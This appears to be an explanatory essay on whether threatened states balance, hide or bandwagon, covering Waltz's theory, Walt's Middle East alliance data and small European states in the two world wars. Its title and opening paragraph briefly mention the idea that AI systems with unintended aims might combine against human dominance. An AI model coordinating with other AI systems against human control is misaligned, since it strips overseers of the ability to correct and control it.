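# How often weaker states balanced, hid or sided with the stronger power, and what this implies for AI systems

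## The claim that threatened states balance

The balance of power, one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics, is that when one state grows strong enough to dominate the others, they tend to oppose it by arming or by allying with one another, so no state rules them all for long. Fiammenghi notes in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) that many scholars find the first explicit statement of the idea in "For the Megalopolitans", a speech by the Athenian orator Demosthenes. Since the 1980s historians and political scientists have disputed whether states usually behaved this way, because many threatened states stayed neutral, looked for a protector or sided with the stronger power. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the idea, and expect AI systems to combine against human dominance if they have aims their developers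 did not intend.

### Waltz's argument of 1979

Most of the modern dispute goes back to *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz was a realist, one of a school that sees international politics as a struggle for power among states. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had doubted that the balance of power worked well. Waltz treated it as something like a law and attributed it to the structure of the international system, whereas others had credited the skill of diplomats, as Vasquez (1997) explains in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, a long critique of the research that Waltz inspired.

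The argument assumes that every state wants at least to survive. States live in anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above them can protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and states may trade, sign treaties and live at peace for decades. But a government that faces invasion must rely on its own forces and on whatever allies it can find, a condition that Waltz called self-help.

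Under self-help, a state's safety depends on how its strength compares with that of others, so states tend to side against the strongest. A state that pulls well ahead endangers the rest even if it has no hostile plans today, since nobody can be sure when it will use its strength. A weaker state that makes terms with the leader and helps it win ends up at the mercy of a partner that no longer needs it. If it joins the weaker side instead, its contribution counts for more and its partners are less able to dominate it afterwards.

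Waltz added a mechanism that does not depend on every government reasoning this way. States that handle threats badly lose influence, territory or their independence, and the survivors copy what worked for others. He called these processes competition and socialization. He argued that balances tend to form whether or not any state intends to create one.

According to Waltz, balance-of-power politics requires only that the order be anarchic and that it be "populated by units wishing to survive". These conditions do not include democracy, ideology or able statesmen, so the theory should apply in any century and on any continent where both hold. This breadth also exposes the theory to counterexamples. Vasquez points out that Europe before the Second World War met both conditions, and concludes that a failure to balance there should count as evidence against Waltz. In *Structural Realism after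 the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumes have changed. A defender who excuses a failure on that ground has to show that anarchy or the wish to survive was missing.

In Waltz's theory, states may have to fight wars to keep a balance, so the outbreak of a war is not evidence against his claim. He wrote that states "tend" to balance but did not say how often. He also remarked in passing that states in an anarchic system typically balance rather than join the stronger side. Vasquez counts that remark among the theory's few unambiguous empirical predictions, and later researchers set out to test it.

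### Trying, combining and succeeding

The claim that "states balance" may mean that threatened states try to offset the stronger power, that they form coalitions against it, or that no state achieves hegemony, meaning enough strength to dominate the others in its system. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows. Arland has a strength of 10, Borland 6 and Corland 5. Arland wants to rule the other two. It can beat either one alone, but together they have a strength of 11 and can hold it off.

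Suppose Borland and Corland both feel threatened by Arland. Borland builds its military strength up to 7 and Corland to 6, and each looks for an ally. But each insists that the other garrison the exposed frontier, so they never sign a treaty, and Arland defeats them one after the other. Both states tried to balance, but no coalition formed and Arland became a hegemon. Now suppose they do sign a treaty, but Arland overruns Borland before Corland's army can arrive. In this case a coalition formed, and Arland still became a hegemon.

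Conversely, the outcomes that balancing is supposed to produce can occur without it. Borland and Corland might sign a pact against the stronger Arland because it is busy overseas and they want one of its rich provinces, without either trying to restore a balance. Or they might do nothing while a war of succession cuts Arland's strength to 5, which would prevent hegemony without any balancing.

The hardest case to count is the one where Borland alone builds its strength up from 6 to 10 while Corland declares itself neutral. Fiammenghi gives a similar example with five states, in which one rises, one resists and three stand aside. Many scholars would say that balancing did not occur, because most states chose not to balance. Others would say it did, provided that the single resister did enough to restore rough equality. Fiammenghi traces the disagreement to Waltz's book. In one chapter Waltz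 presents the balance as an outcome that may arise whatever policies states adopt, but in another his account of competition and socialization suggests that nearly all states will end up behaving alike.

Most of the researchers who tested the theory took it as a claim about behaviour and asked what share of threatened states balanced. That is a fair test of the argument that fear of the strong moves states to oppose them, but a poor test of whether hegemony fails, because one or two determined opponents might be enough to prevent it. A record in which every would-be hegemon fell short would not by itself establish that states balanced, since overreach or civil war might account for some of the failures. Joint balancing, in which several weaker actors combine against the same dominant one, is a narrower idea than either balancing or failed hegemony, and it excludes a state that arms alone.

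### The responses open to a threatened state

Waltz treated balancing and bandwagoning as opposites. Later writers found that the two did not cover all the responses they saw in the historical record, so they added others.

| Response | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Opposes the strongest or most threatening power, by arming (internal balancing) or by allying with others (external balancing) | France and Russia, both wary of Germany, concluded an alliance in 1894 |
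| Bandwagoning, strict sense | Aligns with the source of danger | Bulgaria joined the Axis in March 1941 with German troops across the Danube |
| Bandwagoning, broad sense | Joins the stronger side, including for gain | Italy entered the war beside Germany in June 1940, when France was already losing |
| Hiding | Avoids the threat by ignoring it, declaring neutrality, withdrawing or seeking another power's protection | Switzerland stayed neutral in both world wars |
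| Shelter-seeking | Relies on a stronger state or an institution for protection; a form of hiding | Iceland, which has no army, relies on NATO and the United States |
| Transcending | Tries to remove the threat through law, institutions or a general settlement | Russia, hard pressed by the cost of new weapons, called the Hague peace conference of 1899 |
| Buck-passing | Leaves the cost of resisting to another threatened state | On one reading, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each left Germany to the others in the 1930s |
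| Hedging | Keeps ties with rival powers at once so as not to commit to either | Singapore gives American warships access to its naval base and trades heavily with China |

The strict sense of bandwagoning comes from Stephen Walt, who argued in 1987 that states balance against threats rather than power as such. The broad sense comes from Randall Schweller's work in 1994. That same year, the historian Paul Schroeder introduced hiding and transcending while arguing that European states had met threats in many ways besides balancing. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder had used buck-passing in 1990 to explain why states sometimes fail to balance when theorists would expect them to.

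The boundaries between these responses are less distinct than they look in a table. If a small state signs a defence treaty with the great power that threatens it, the treaty is bandwagoning in Walt's sense. If the threat comes from elsewhere, a researcher might record the treaty as external balancing or shelter-seeking, depending on whether the small state adds anything to the common effort or only receives protection. The classification therefore depends on the researcher's judgement about who threatened whom and what the small state hoped to get.

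Neutrality raises a similar difficulty. An article on the website E-International Relations defines it as a legal condition in which a state declares that it will stay out of a war and aid neither side, but also calls it a political strategy. Observers can easily see the legal status but often can't identify the strategy. A neutral government may be hiding, passing the buck to a neighbour that it expects to fight, or waiting to join whichever side is winning later.

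Buck-passing is even harder to identify, because it mostly means not acting. Vasquez asks whether Britain, France and the Soviet Union passed the buck in the late 1930s or were merely slow to balance. He thinks it more plausible that Britain and France were pursuing appeasement because of the lessons they had drawn from the First World War. A researcher whose study ends in 1938 could record a different response for the same government than one whose study ends in 1940.

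### Second-rank great powers and small states

"Weaker state" can mean any state weaker than the dominant power, including both second-rank great powers and small states. A second-rank great power, such as Austria or Prussia facing Napoleon's France, is strong enough for its choice to affect who wins, but a small state usually is not. Waltz built his theory around the great powers of an era. Most of the argument for balancing likewise assumes a state strong enough to affect the outcome, while many of the counterexamples are small states.

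In the invented example, if Corland, with a strength of 5, deserts the coalition against Arland, the coalition falls from 11 to 6 and loses. If Dorland, with a strength of 0.5, joins, the coalition rises from 11 to 11.5, but it would have held anyway. Dorland would expose itself to Arland's revenge without changing the outcome, so it may do best to stay out of the way or make terms early. Nine states of Dorland's size would have a combined strength of 4.5, nearly as much as Corland, but each chooses separately and can see that its own 0.5 will not decide the outcome.

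Even a weak state's fate can change what a great power does. In 1914 the British cabinet was split over entering the war until Germany violated Belgian neutrality. Still, whether a small state balances is only weak evidence for or against a theory about great powers. Similarly, Vasquez, a critic of the theory, conceded that Walt's findings, which came mainly from the Middle East, damaged it less than the same findings about the major European states would have.

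The percentage that balance can also take almost any value, depending on how many of each kind of state a researcher counts. If three second-rank great powers balance in a crisis and nine small states hide, the correct figure is 25 per cent for all the states and 100 per cent for the great powers alone.

### What a claim about frequency needs

To say that states "usually" or "rarely" balanced, a researcher must first choose which decisions to count. This means settling which states were threatened, in which years, and whether a government that faced the same threat for a decade made one decision or ten. The researcher must also decide whether to include states already under attack. Schroeder wrote of Napoleon's opponents that they resisted "because France kept on attacking them", and a state that fights back against an invader has had little chance to choose anything else.

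The researcher next needs a rule for sorting the cases, and should fix it before looking at the results. Italy's decision to join Germany's war in 1940 is hard to class as bandwagoning under Walt's strict definition, because Mussolini seems to have acted for gain rather than from fear of Germany. Under Schweller's definition, it is a clear case. Neither definition is wrong, but the share of cases counted as bandwagoning under one cannot refute the share counted under the other.

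A percentage must also be compared with a rival expectation, and Vasquez found this the weakest part of the literature. Waltz expected states to oppose concentrated power. Other realists, including Robert Gilpin and the power transition theorists A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, did not expect balancing to be the prevalent response. When Schroeder published his evidence against Waltz, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman defended realism by replying that balancing, bandwagoning, hiding and even transcending were all compatible with its assumptions. They added that Waltz himself had accepted that states might fail to balance when there are several great powers. Vasquez compared this to a bet on the terms "heads, I win; tails, you lose". A count of responses cannot test realism as a whole if every response confirms some version of it.

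His complaint has less force against a single author who commits to a prediction. The Elmans conceded this when they granted that Waltz expects balancing in the aggregate, and that evidence of its rarity would be a problem for him. But a claim about the aggregate still has to specify what balancing is compared with. Suppose that of 100 threatened states, 45 balanced, 25 bandwagoned and 30 hid. Balancing was then more common than bandwagoning, as Waltz and Walt both predicted. But only a minority balanced, so a reader who had expected threatened states to balance as a rule would have been wrong about most of them.

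## Walt's count of Middle East alliances, 1955–1979

Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz, carried out the first large test of whether states balance or bandwagon. He set out his theory in a 1985 article and tested it in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), using Middle East alliances from 1955 to 1979. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. But he thought Waltz was wrong about what states balance against. In Walt's view, they oppose the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest.

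President Reagan warned in 1983 that if the United States failed to defend itself in Central America, its credibility would collapse and its alliances would crumble. This fear assumes that allies bandwagon once their protector looks weak. Walt reasoned in a follow-up article, *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), that if states did bandwagon, empires would be easy to build, because each conquest would bring in new followers. They would also be fragile, because a minor setback could start a wave of defections. If states mostly balance, an aggressor meets more resistance as it advances, and a protector can lose a small contest without losing its allies.

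### Threat and power

Waltz had written that secondary states, when free to choose, "flock to the weaker side". Walt pointed out that the great coalitions of the twentieth century were the stronger side. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the share of Germany's opponents rose to 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

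These wartime figures are weaker evidence than they look. A successful coalition is usually stronger than its target, as Borland and Corland were once combined against Arland, so we can't infer from its size whether its members feared the strongest single state. The Cold War is better evidence for Walt. In 1950 the United States was by far the strongest state, with about 40 per cent of the world's output to the Soviet Union's 13.5 per cent, yet most of the other industrial countries allied with it. By the 1980s the American side had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet side.

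Walt explained this by arguing that governments judge danger from four sources:

- **Aggregate power:** a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- **Geographic proximity:** how near the state is, since neighbours can attack more easily than distant powers.
- **Offensive capability:** its capacity to invade or coerce others, as opposed to forces suited mainly to defence.
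- **Aggressive intentions:** what other governments believe it wants, whether or not they are right.

The Soviet Union looked dangerous by all four measures. It was large and close to many of the states it might attack. It planned for offensive war because it might have to fight on more than one front, and it supported world revolution. The United States had more power, but two oceans separated it from most other countries and it had tolerant relations with its two neighbours. Walt called his theory balance of threat and regarded it as a refinement of Waltz's.

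The refinement fits more cases, but it is also harder to refute. A researcher can estimate a country's industrial output without knowing who its enemies were. Perceived intentions are harder to establish, and researchers may be tempted to infer them from the alliances those intentions are supposed to explain. Walt acknowledged that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replied that a balance of power is too. In his review essay *Alliances, Balance, and Stability* (1991), which discusses Walt's book, Glenn Snyder noted that earlier writers who spoke of balancing against power had sometimes warned that a powerful state might develop aggressive intentions. The older theory was therefore closer to Walt's than the contrast between power and threat suggests.

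### The cases and the coding

Walt defined an alliance as a formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states, so he could count a government that had signed no treaty. He identified 36 alliances, which he listed in an appendix. They involved 86 national decisions, since he counted one for each member, or three for an alliance of three states.

For each decision, Walt also had to identify who was threatening the government that made it. He judged this from the diplomatic history of the period, which fills two chapters of the book, using the four sources of threat as a guide rather than combining them into a numerical score. He then classed each decision as balancing or as bandwagoning in the strict sense.

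By these rules, bandwagoning was rare. According to Branislav Slantchev's summary of the book (2001), Walt found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances, and that states were more likely to combine against a power with strong offensive forces and aggressive aims. He also found that the United States and the Soviet Union picked partners in the region to balance each other, while the regional states cared little about the global balance and allied mainly in response to one another.

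So the two strongest states in the world did some of the balancing that Walt counted, and their choices are weak evidence of how weaker states respond to a dominant one. The 86 decisions were also not independent. A small group of governments made them while reacting to each other year after year, and many were decisions to side with or against Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. If something peculiar to Nasser's Egypt made its neighbours balance, it would affect a large part of the count.

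### Saudi Arabia in 1957 and Jordan in 1967

In 1955 Iraq tried to lead the Arab states through the Baghdad Pact, a treaty network that linked it with Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan. Saudi Arabia and Syria feared the pact and aligned with Egypt against it. Jordan followed because Egypt's leader, Nasser, used the popularity of Arab nationalism to intimidate its vulnerable government. By the end of the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, Nasser was the dominant figure in Arab politics.

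Nasser's success made Egypt seem a greater danger than Iraq to its neighbours, and in 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan left the Egyptian alliance and joined Iraq, which they had just been opposing. This is balancing by Walt's definition, and it is also joint balancing. It also illustrates why Walt preferred to explain alliances by threat rather than power. Egypt's territory and population had hardly changed in two years, but its ambitions and its influence inside other Arab countries had grown.

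The United States also encouraged the Saudis and Jordanians to break with Nasser. Under the Eisenhower Doctrine of 1957, it offered help to Middle Eastern governments that resisted communism. Fear of Egypt explains why the two wanted to leave Nasser's alliance, but without the American offer they might not have felt able to leave so soon.

Ten years later Jordan made the opposite choice. Nasser had renewed his propaganda war against the Jordanian and Saudi monarchies and aligned Egypt with a radical new government in Syria. But at the end of May 1967, as war with Israel approached, King Hussein of Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. Israel attacked on 5 June and routed the Arab armies in six days. James Morrow, in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), names Jordan's alignment with Egypt as one of Walt's bandwagoning cases, since Hussein had joined a state that was threatening his throne.

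But Morrow cites it as an example of a bandwagoning alliance that forms because a third state, here Israel, threatens both partners. Anyone who thinks Israel was Jordan's main enemy that May would call the same pact balancing. Hussein had reason to fear both Israel and Egypt, and he may have feared most of all that his own subjects would be angry if he stayed out. The treaty itself doesn't show which fear mattered most, so its code depends on how the historian ranks the dangers.

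### When Walt expected bandwagoning

Walt expected weak states to bandwagon rather than balance, because they add little to a defensive coalition but can still provoke the threatening power. He expected the same of states with no useful allies available. A state that is too confident of allied support may also fail to balance, because it can leave that to its allies.

Having a strong neighbour makes both problems worse, because the neighbour can overrun a small state before help arrives. Walt cited Finland, which made terms with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Its president, Urho Kekkonen, argued that if Finland allied with a distant great power, it would have to guard the Russian border, be the first to be invaded, and have no say over war or peace.

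A state also needs some reason to think that submission will work. In the cases Walt classed as bandwagoning, governments hoped the threatening power would moderate its aims once they sided with it. States usually balance in peacetime, when they can still deter an attack, or early in a war, when they can still defeat it. Once the outcome looks certain, weaker states have more reason to join the winner.

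States in the Middle East rarely lacked potential allies in these years, because two rival superpowers were competing for partners there. A government that quarrelled with one could usually ask the other for weapons and money. Walt recognised this, and Snyder's essay cites his description of the region as a system of several powers within a global system of two, along with his finding that states there preferred a superpower's support to alignment with their neighbours. Balancing is more likely in a region with two outside protectors. Walt's own conditions imply that he would have found more bandwagoning if a single power had dominated the region with no rival willing to help.

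### Iran, Turkey and India

Walt's 1988 follow-up examined the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, each of which bordered the Soviet Union or China. Walt concluded that balance of threat explained their choices better than balance of power or bandwagoning did.

Iran in 1946 was a hard test because it was weak, bordered the Soviet Union and had no firm promise of help. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war, and breakaway republics had appeared there in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. Ahmad Qavam, the prime minister, at first made concessions. He agreed to an oil deal with Moscow, though he made it conditional on a complete Soviet withdrawal and could expect parliament to reject it. In August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet.

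Over the same months Qavam and the Shah repeatedly asked George Allen, the American ambassador, what support they could count on, and got cautious answers. In early October the State Department told Allen that Iran was primarily responsible for its own independence. The Shah still ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers on 17 October. Washington announced a sale of military equipment on 28 October, and the Iranian government went ahead with its plans to retake Azerbaijan.

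Walt used this sequence to argue that Iran resisted because it felt threatened and did not need an American guarantee first. He also reported that several historians think Allen's private pressure was crucial. On 11 October Allen had urged Qavam to act against the Tudeh, and three days later he repeated his warnings to the Shah. The record fits either view, but it rules out a simple link between weakness and submission. Still, a researcher who stopped in August, when the Tudeh was in the cabinet, might well have recorded appeasement.

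Turkey's resistance was clearer. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have let it build bases there, and Turkey declared that it would fight alone if necessary. Turkey then asked to join NATO. Britain and France turned down the first request, arguing that Turkey was not European, but its firm opposition to the Soviet Union and its part in the Korean War overcame their objections.

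Walt's treatment of an earlier Turkish decision raises the same difficulty as Jordan's pact of 1967. Late in the Second World War, Turkey moved towards the Allies as Germany was losing. Walt conceded that this might look like bandwagoning, but called it balancing because Turkey wanted British or American support against Russia. He has good historical grounds for this reading. However, he counted Turkey's move as balancing because of a third country, Russia, while the presence of Israel did not lead him to classify Jordan's pact the same way. Both judgements may be right, but a second researcher could not reproduce them from the definitions alone.

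India was officially non-aligned between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had expected good relations with China until the border war of 1962. India then balanced against China by taking arms from both superpowers, $92 million worth from the United States between 1962 and 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union between 1962 and May 1964. A coder therefore has to specify the threat before classifying India as neutral.

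By 1988 Walt had also loosened his two categories. He treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types that real behaviour only approximates, and wrote that balancing "does not require unremitting hostility" to the state being balanced against. He thought states did best to align with one side and stay on cordial terms with the other, which is close to what later writers call hedging. This looser view describes Iran and India better than a strict choice between two camps would, but it makes it harder to say which behaviour would have counted against the theory.

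Walt made one forecast specific enough to check, which was that revolutionary Iran would return to at least amicable relations with Washington. Iran regarded the United States and the Soviet Union as two "Satans" and had put ideology above security, but Walt expected the nearness of the Soviet Union to push it back towards the United States as revolutionary fervour faded. The reconciliation never came, although the Soviet Union's break-up in 1991 removed the threat on which Walt had based his forecast.

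### Ideology and domestic needs

Walt compared his explanation with several others, including ideology and foreign aid, and found a modest association between ideology and alignment. The Soviet Union favoured "progressive" governments that opposed Western imperialism, and the United States favoured monarchies and democracies. Among the Arab states, however, he thought ideology divided more than it united. Pan-Arabism, the movement to join the Arabs in one nation, implied a single leader, so every other ruler had reason to fear losing his position. Egypt and Syria formed a union in 1958, but it collapsed three years later after a coup in Damascus.

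In *Unity in Action* (2004), James Lebovic argued that Walt had exaggerated these quarrels and underrated what the Arab states had in common. He studied Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian organisations using two event datasets, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank (1948–1978) and the World Event Interaction Survey (1966–1993). Both record what governments did to one another, as reported in the news, and class each act as cooperative or hostile. To see which actors behaved alike, he used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which series rise and fall together.

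Lebovic found that into the 1970s the divisions Walt described never fully outweighed the unity against Israel among the parties that confronted it directly. Israel's main adversaries agreed with one another more than they clashed, and an important reason was their conflict with Israel. By the late 1970s the pattern had become much less orderly. Lebovic concluded that Arab nationalism had limited what Arab leaders could do, and he took the strength, duration and eventual decline of the common front as evidence of ideology's influence.

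A defender of Walt could accept most of these results. Israel had beaten several of these states in war, so a common front against it might be balancing against a threat. The front's decline is harder for Walt to explain, because Israel was receiving more American military aid in the 1970s and had not become weaker. But the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel changed the danger each posed to the other. Ideology and threat changed so close together that we cannot use timing to separate their effects on the front.

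The two studies also measured different things. Governments can denounce the same enemy and vote together for years without coordinating their armies. Raymond Kuo's *Following the Leader* describes how the seven members of the Arab League signed a joint defence treaty in 1950 but never combined their armies into an effective force. In Walt's account, the Arab states formed their first effective alliance against Israel only in 1973, once Egypt had given up its bid for dominance. Lebovic's evidence is good reason to doubt that rivalry dominated Arab politics as thoroughly as Walt suggested, but it is weaker evidence about which states would fight alongside each other.

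Michael Barnett and Jack Levy raised a different objection in 1991, after studying Egypt's alignments from 1962 to 1973. Arming at home uses up a government's money and political support, which gives it a reason to look for an ally instead. Barnett and Levy found that economic and political constraints inside Egypt affected this choice, and that its alliances brought in resources for dealing with domestic and foreign threats. An alliance with Moscow could therefore look like balancing against Israel and also help keep Egypt's government in power.

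Walt had partly anticipated this by testing whether foreign aid creates allies. He found that aid alone could not win over a state whose aims conflicted with the donor's, and that recipients kept their freedom because they could turn to another supplier. But he was testing whether a donor could buy an ally, not why a ruler wanted one, which was Barnett and Levy's question. A ruler may choose a partner who shares his enemies, as Walt expected, and still want the alliance mainly because he can't afford to arm without it. Barnett and Levy's evidence largely preserves Walt's account of whom Egypt sided with, but it weakens the inference that foreign danger was the only motive.

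### The states that made no alliance

Morrow thought Walt's main result was unsurprising. Allies need a common interest. Two states with the same enemy already have one, but a state usually shares little with the one that threatens it. A list of alliances will therefore contain many against threatening states and few with them, even if many threatened governments made no alliance at all.

Walt's own history includes behaviour of this kind. During the War of Attrition, the fighting between Egypt and Israel along the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970, the other Arab states left most of the burden to Egypt, which Slantchev calls buck-passing in his summary. A count of new alliances would miss this, as well as any state that armed by itself or declared itself neutral. Snyder similarly notes that some states in the 1930s neither balanced nor bandwagoned. Walt later argued with the political scientist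 Robert Kaufman about that decade.

Walt partly answered the criticism in a 1988 article. He explained that the issue was the "relative propensity for states to balance or bandwagon", because the leader of an alliance can judge from it how hard it must work to prevent defections. A sample of alliances is reasonable for that purpose, and his finding that governments seldom allied with the state they feared survives most of the criticism. But the 86 decisions cover only governments that had already chosen to align with someone, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of threatened states that balanced.

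## What small European states did in the two world wars

Walt's 86 decisions left out governments that allied with no one. Most of Europe's small states began both world wars without allies, and historians know what each did when a great power threatened it, even if it signed no alliance. Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, defines a small state by its limited capacity to threaten a great power or to defend itself against an equally determined one. By that definition, Poland in 1939 is a borderline case, and the other states below clearly qualify.

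### Fourteen states, 1914–1918

Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland entered the period as neutrals under great-power guarantees. Kolnberger (2024) explains in *Forever small*, a long history of Luxembourg's security, that the nineteenth-century great powers gave such guarantees to remove causes of dispute among themselves. The other neutral states had chosen neutrality and could abandon it. The table leaves out Albania, which had no effective government by the autumn of 1914. "Central Powers" means Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners, and "Allies" means their opponents.

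| State | Policy before the war | Choice when threatened | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Neutral under guarantee since 1839 | Refused German troops passage and fought | Germany, August 1914 |
| Luxembourg | Neutral under guarantee since 1867, with no real army | Protested but did not fight | Germany, August 1914 |
| Netherlands | Neutral | Mobilised and stayed neutral | None |
| Denmark | Neutral | Stayed neutral; mined its straits at Germany's request | None |
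| Norway | Neutral | Stayed neutral, with much of its shipping in Britain's service | None |
| Sweden | Neutral | Stayed neutral and sold iron ore to Germany | None |
| Switzerland | Neutral under guarantee since 1815 | Mobilised and stayed neutral | None |
| Spain | No binding alliance | Stayed neutral | None |
| Portugal | Allied to Britain | Stayed out until 1916, then seized German ships, and Germany declared war | None in Europe |
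| Serbia | Looked to Russia for support | Rejected part of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum and fought | Austria-Hungary, 1914; overrun in 1915 |
| Montenegro | Close to Serbia and Russia | Joined Serbia | Austria-Hungary, January 1916 |
| Bulgaria | Unaligned after its defeat in 1913 | Joined the Central Powers in October 1915 | Allies, September 1918 |
| Romania | Secretly allied to Austria-Hungary since 1883 | Stayed neutral, then joined the Allies in August 1916 | Central Powers, autumn 1916 |
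| Greece | Allied to Serbia | Stayed neutral until 1917, when the Allies forced out its king and it joined them | Allied landing, 1915; Bulgarian and German troops, 1916 |

Twelve of the fourteen small states tried to stay out of the fighting, and six of those were still neutral and uninvaded when it ended. None of Belgium's neutral neighbours came to its defence.

Bulgaria and Romania joined the First World War to gain territory, and each waited until one side looked likely to win. Bulgaria mainly wanted the part of Macedonia that Serbia had taken in 1913. The Allies could hardly give away land held by Serbia, their partner, but Germany could. By the late summer of 1915, the Russian armies were retreating and the Allied landing at Gallipoli had stalled, and Bulgaria sided with Germany. Romania joined the Allies in 1916, when they promised it Transylvania and a Russian offensive seemed to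 be breaking Austria-Hungary. It misjudged the moment, and the Central Powers took Bucharest within four months. Romania made peace in May 1918 and declared war on Germany again on 10 November, the day before the armistice.

### The return to neutrality, 1936–1939

After the First World War most small states joined the League of Nations, whose members pledged to impose economic sanctions on an aggressor. In 1935 the League imposed them on Italy for attacking Ethiopia. The sanctions left out oil and did not stop Italy from conquering the country. On 1 July 1936 Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland announced that they no longer felt bound to apply sanctions while the League enforced its rules unevenly. Two years later the Oslo group, a trade grouping of the Nordic and Low Countries, declared that sanctions were optional for its members.

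In Schroeder's terms, these governments had tried transcending and were going back to hiding. They feared that joining sanctions against Germany would provoke it and that the larger League members would do little to protect them. In May 1938 the Nordic states agreed on common neutrality rules, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania passed similar laws over the following winter. The League also released Switzerland, which was already exempt from taking part in military sanctions, from having to join economic ones.

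Belgium gave up more than the others to stay out of alliances, because it already had an ally. It had signed a military accord with France in 1920, after four years of German occupation during the First World War. In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, the demilitarised zone on Belgium's border, and France did not respond with force. That October, King Leopold III announced that Belgium would stay out of alliances. In 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its obligations to them but still promised to defend it.

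The timing suggests that Belgium was avoiding a growing threat, but domestic politics also mattered. Many Flemish voters disliked the French accord, and the government needed Flemish votes in parliament to lengthen military service. It got the longer service after the policy changed. Belgium therefore became neutral while also arming against Germany, so its diplomacy counts as hiding and its defence spending as internal balancing.

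### Twenty-four states, 1936–1941

The next table leaves out Slovakia, which Germany set up as a client state in 1939, and Iceland, a neutral country under the Danish crown, which Britain occupied in May 1940. The Tripartite Pact was the alliance that Germany, Italy and Japan signed in September 1940.

| State | Policy before the war | Choice when threatened | Invasion by the end of 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
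| Austria | Relied on Italy until 1936 | Gave way without fighting | Germany, March 1938 |
| Czechoslovakia | Allied to France and the Soviet Union | Mobilised, then gave up its borderlands when France would not fight | Germany, October 1938 and March 1939 |
| Albania | Tied to Italy by treaty | Refused an ultimatum and resisted briefly | Italy, April 1939 |
| Poland | Allied to France; non-aggression pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union | Refused German demands, accepted a British guarantee and fought | Germany and the Soviet Union, September 1939 |
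| Belgium | Left its French accord in 1936 | Stayed neutral until attacked, then fought | Germany, May 1940 |
| Netherlands | Neutral | Stayed neutral until attacked, then fought | Germany, May 1940 |
| Luxembourg | Neutral | Protested | Germany, May 1940 |
| Denmark | Neutral; non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 | Submitted within hours | Germany, April 1940 |
| Norway | Neutral | Fought for two months | Germany, April 1940 |
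| Sweden | Neutral | Stayed neutral and made concessions to Germany | None |
| Finland | Neutral | Refused Soviet demands and fought; joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 | Soviet Union, November 1939 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Neutral | Accepted Soviet bases in 1939 | Soviet Union, June 1940; Germany, 1941 |
| Switzerland | Neutral | Mobilised, stayed neutral and traded with Germany | None |
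| Ireland | Neutral | Refused Britain the use of its ports but helped it quietly | None |
| Spain | Friendly to Germany and Italy | Stayed out of the war and sent volunteers to fight the Soviet Union | None |
| Portugal | Allied to Britain | Stayed neutral with Britain's consent | None in Europe |
| Turkey | Moved towards Britain and France in 1939 | Signed a treaty with them but did not fight | None |
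| Hungary | Wanted back land lost in 1920 | Joined the Tripartite Pact in November 1940 | None |
| Romania | Friendly to France; Anglo-French guarantee in 1939 | Gave up the guarantee and joined the pact in November 1940 | Soviet Union took Bessarabia, June 1940 |
| Bulgaria | Wanted back land lost in 1913 and 1919 | Joined the pact in March 1941 | None; admitted German troops |
| Yugoslavia | Friendly to France, then drifted towards Germany | Signed the pact; a coup followed two days later | Germany, Italy and Hungary, April 1941 |
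| Greece | Neutral; Anglo-French guarantee in 1939 | Refused an Italian ultimatum and fought | Italy, October 1940; Germany, April 1941 |

When Britain and France declared war in September 1939, twenty of these states were still independent and outside the fighting. By the end of June 1941, other countries had attacked or occupied eleven of them. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had joined the Axis. Only Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland, Spain, Portugal and Turkey had avoided both outcomes.

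Sweijs (2010), in *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, describes an argument that small powers do best to align with a great power as quickly as possible, because they cannot withstand one alone. This argument does not fit the start of either war well, since most small governments waited, and many chose a side only after an invasion left them no alternative.

### Why three states joined the Axis and two resisted

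Carter (2022) notes in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* that revisionist powers, which want to overturn the existing order, often draw strength from alliances with small neighbours. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria all allied with revisionist powers, for different reasons.

Hungary had gained most from German support. Germany and Italy had awarded it part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and northern Transylvania, taken from Romania, in August 1940. Romania had already surrendered Bessarabia to the Soviet Union that June. France had fallen and Britain could not reach the Black Sea, so the Romanian government wanted German troops as protection against further Soviet demands. It also hoped to recover some of its losses. Bulgaria did not side with Germany until March 1941, when Germany needed a route to Greece. It received Greek and Yugoslav land after letting the German army through, but it never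 declared war on the Soviet Union.

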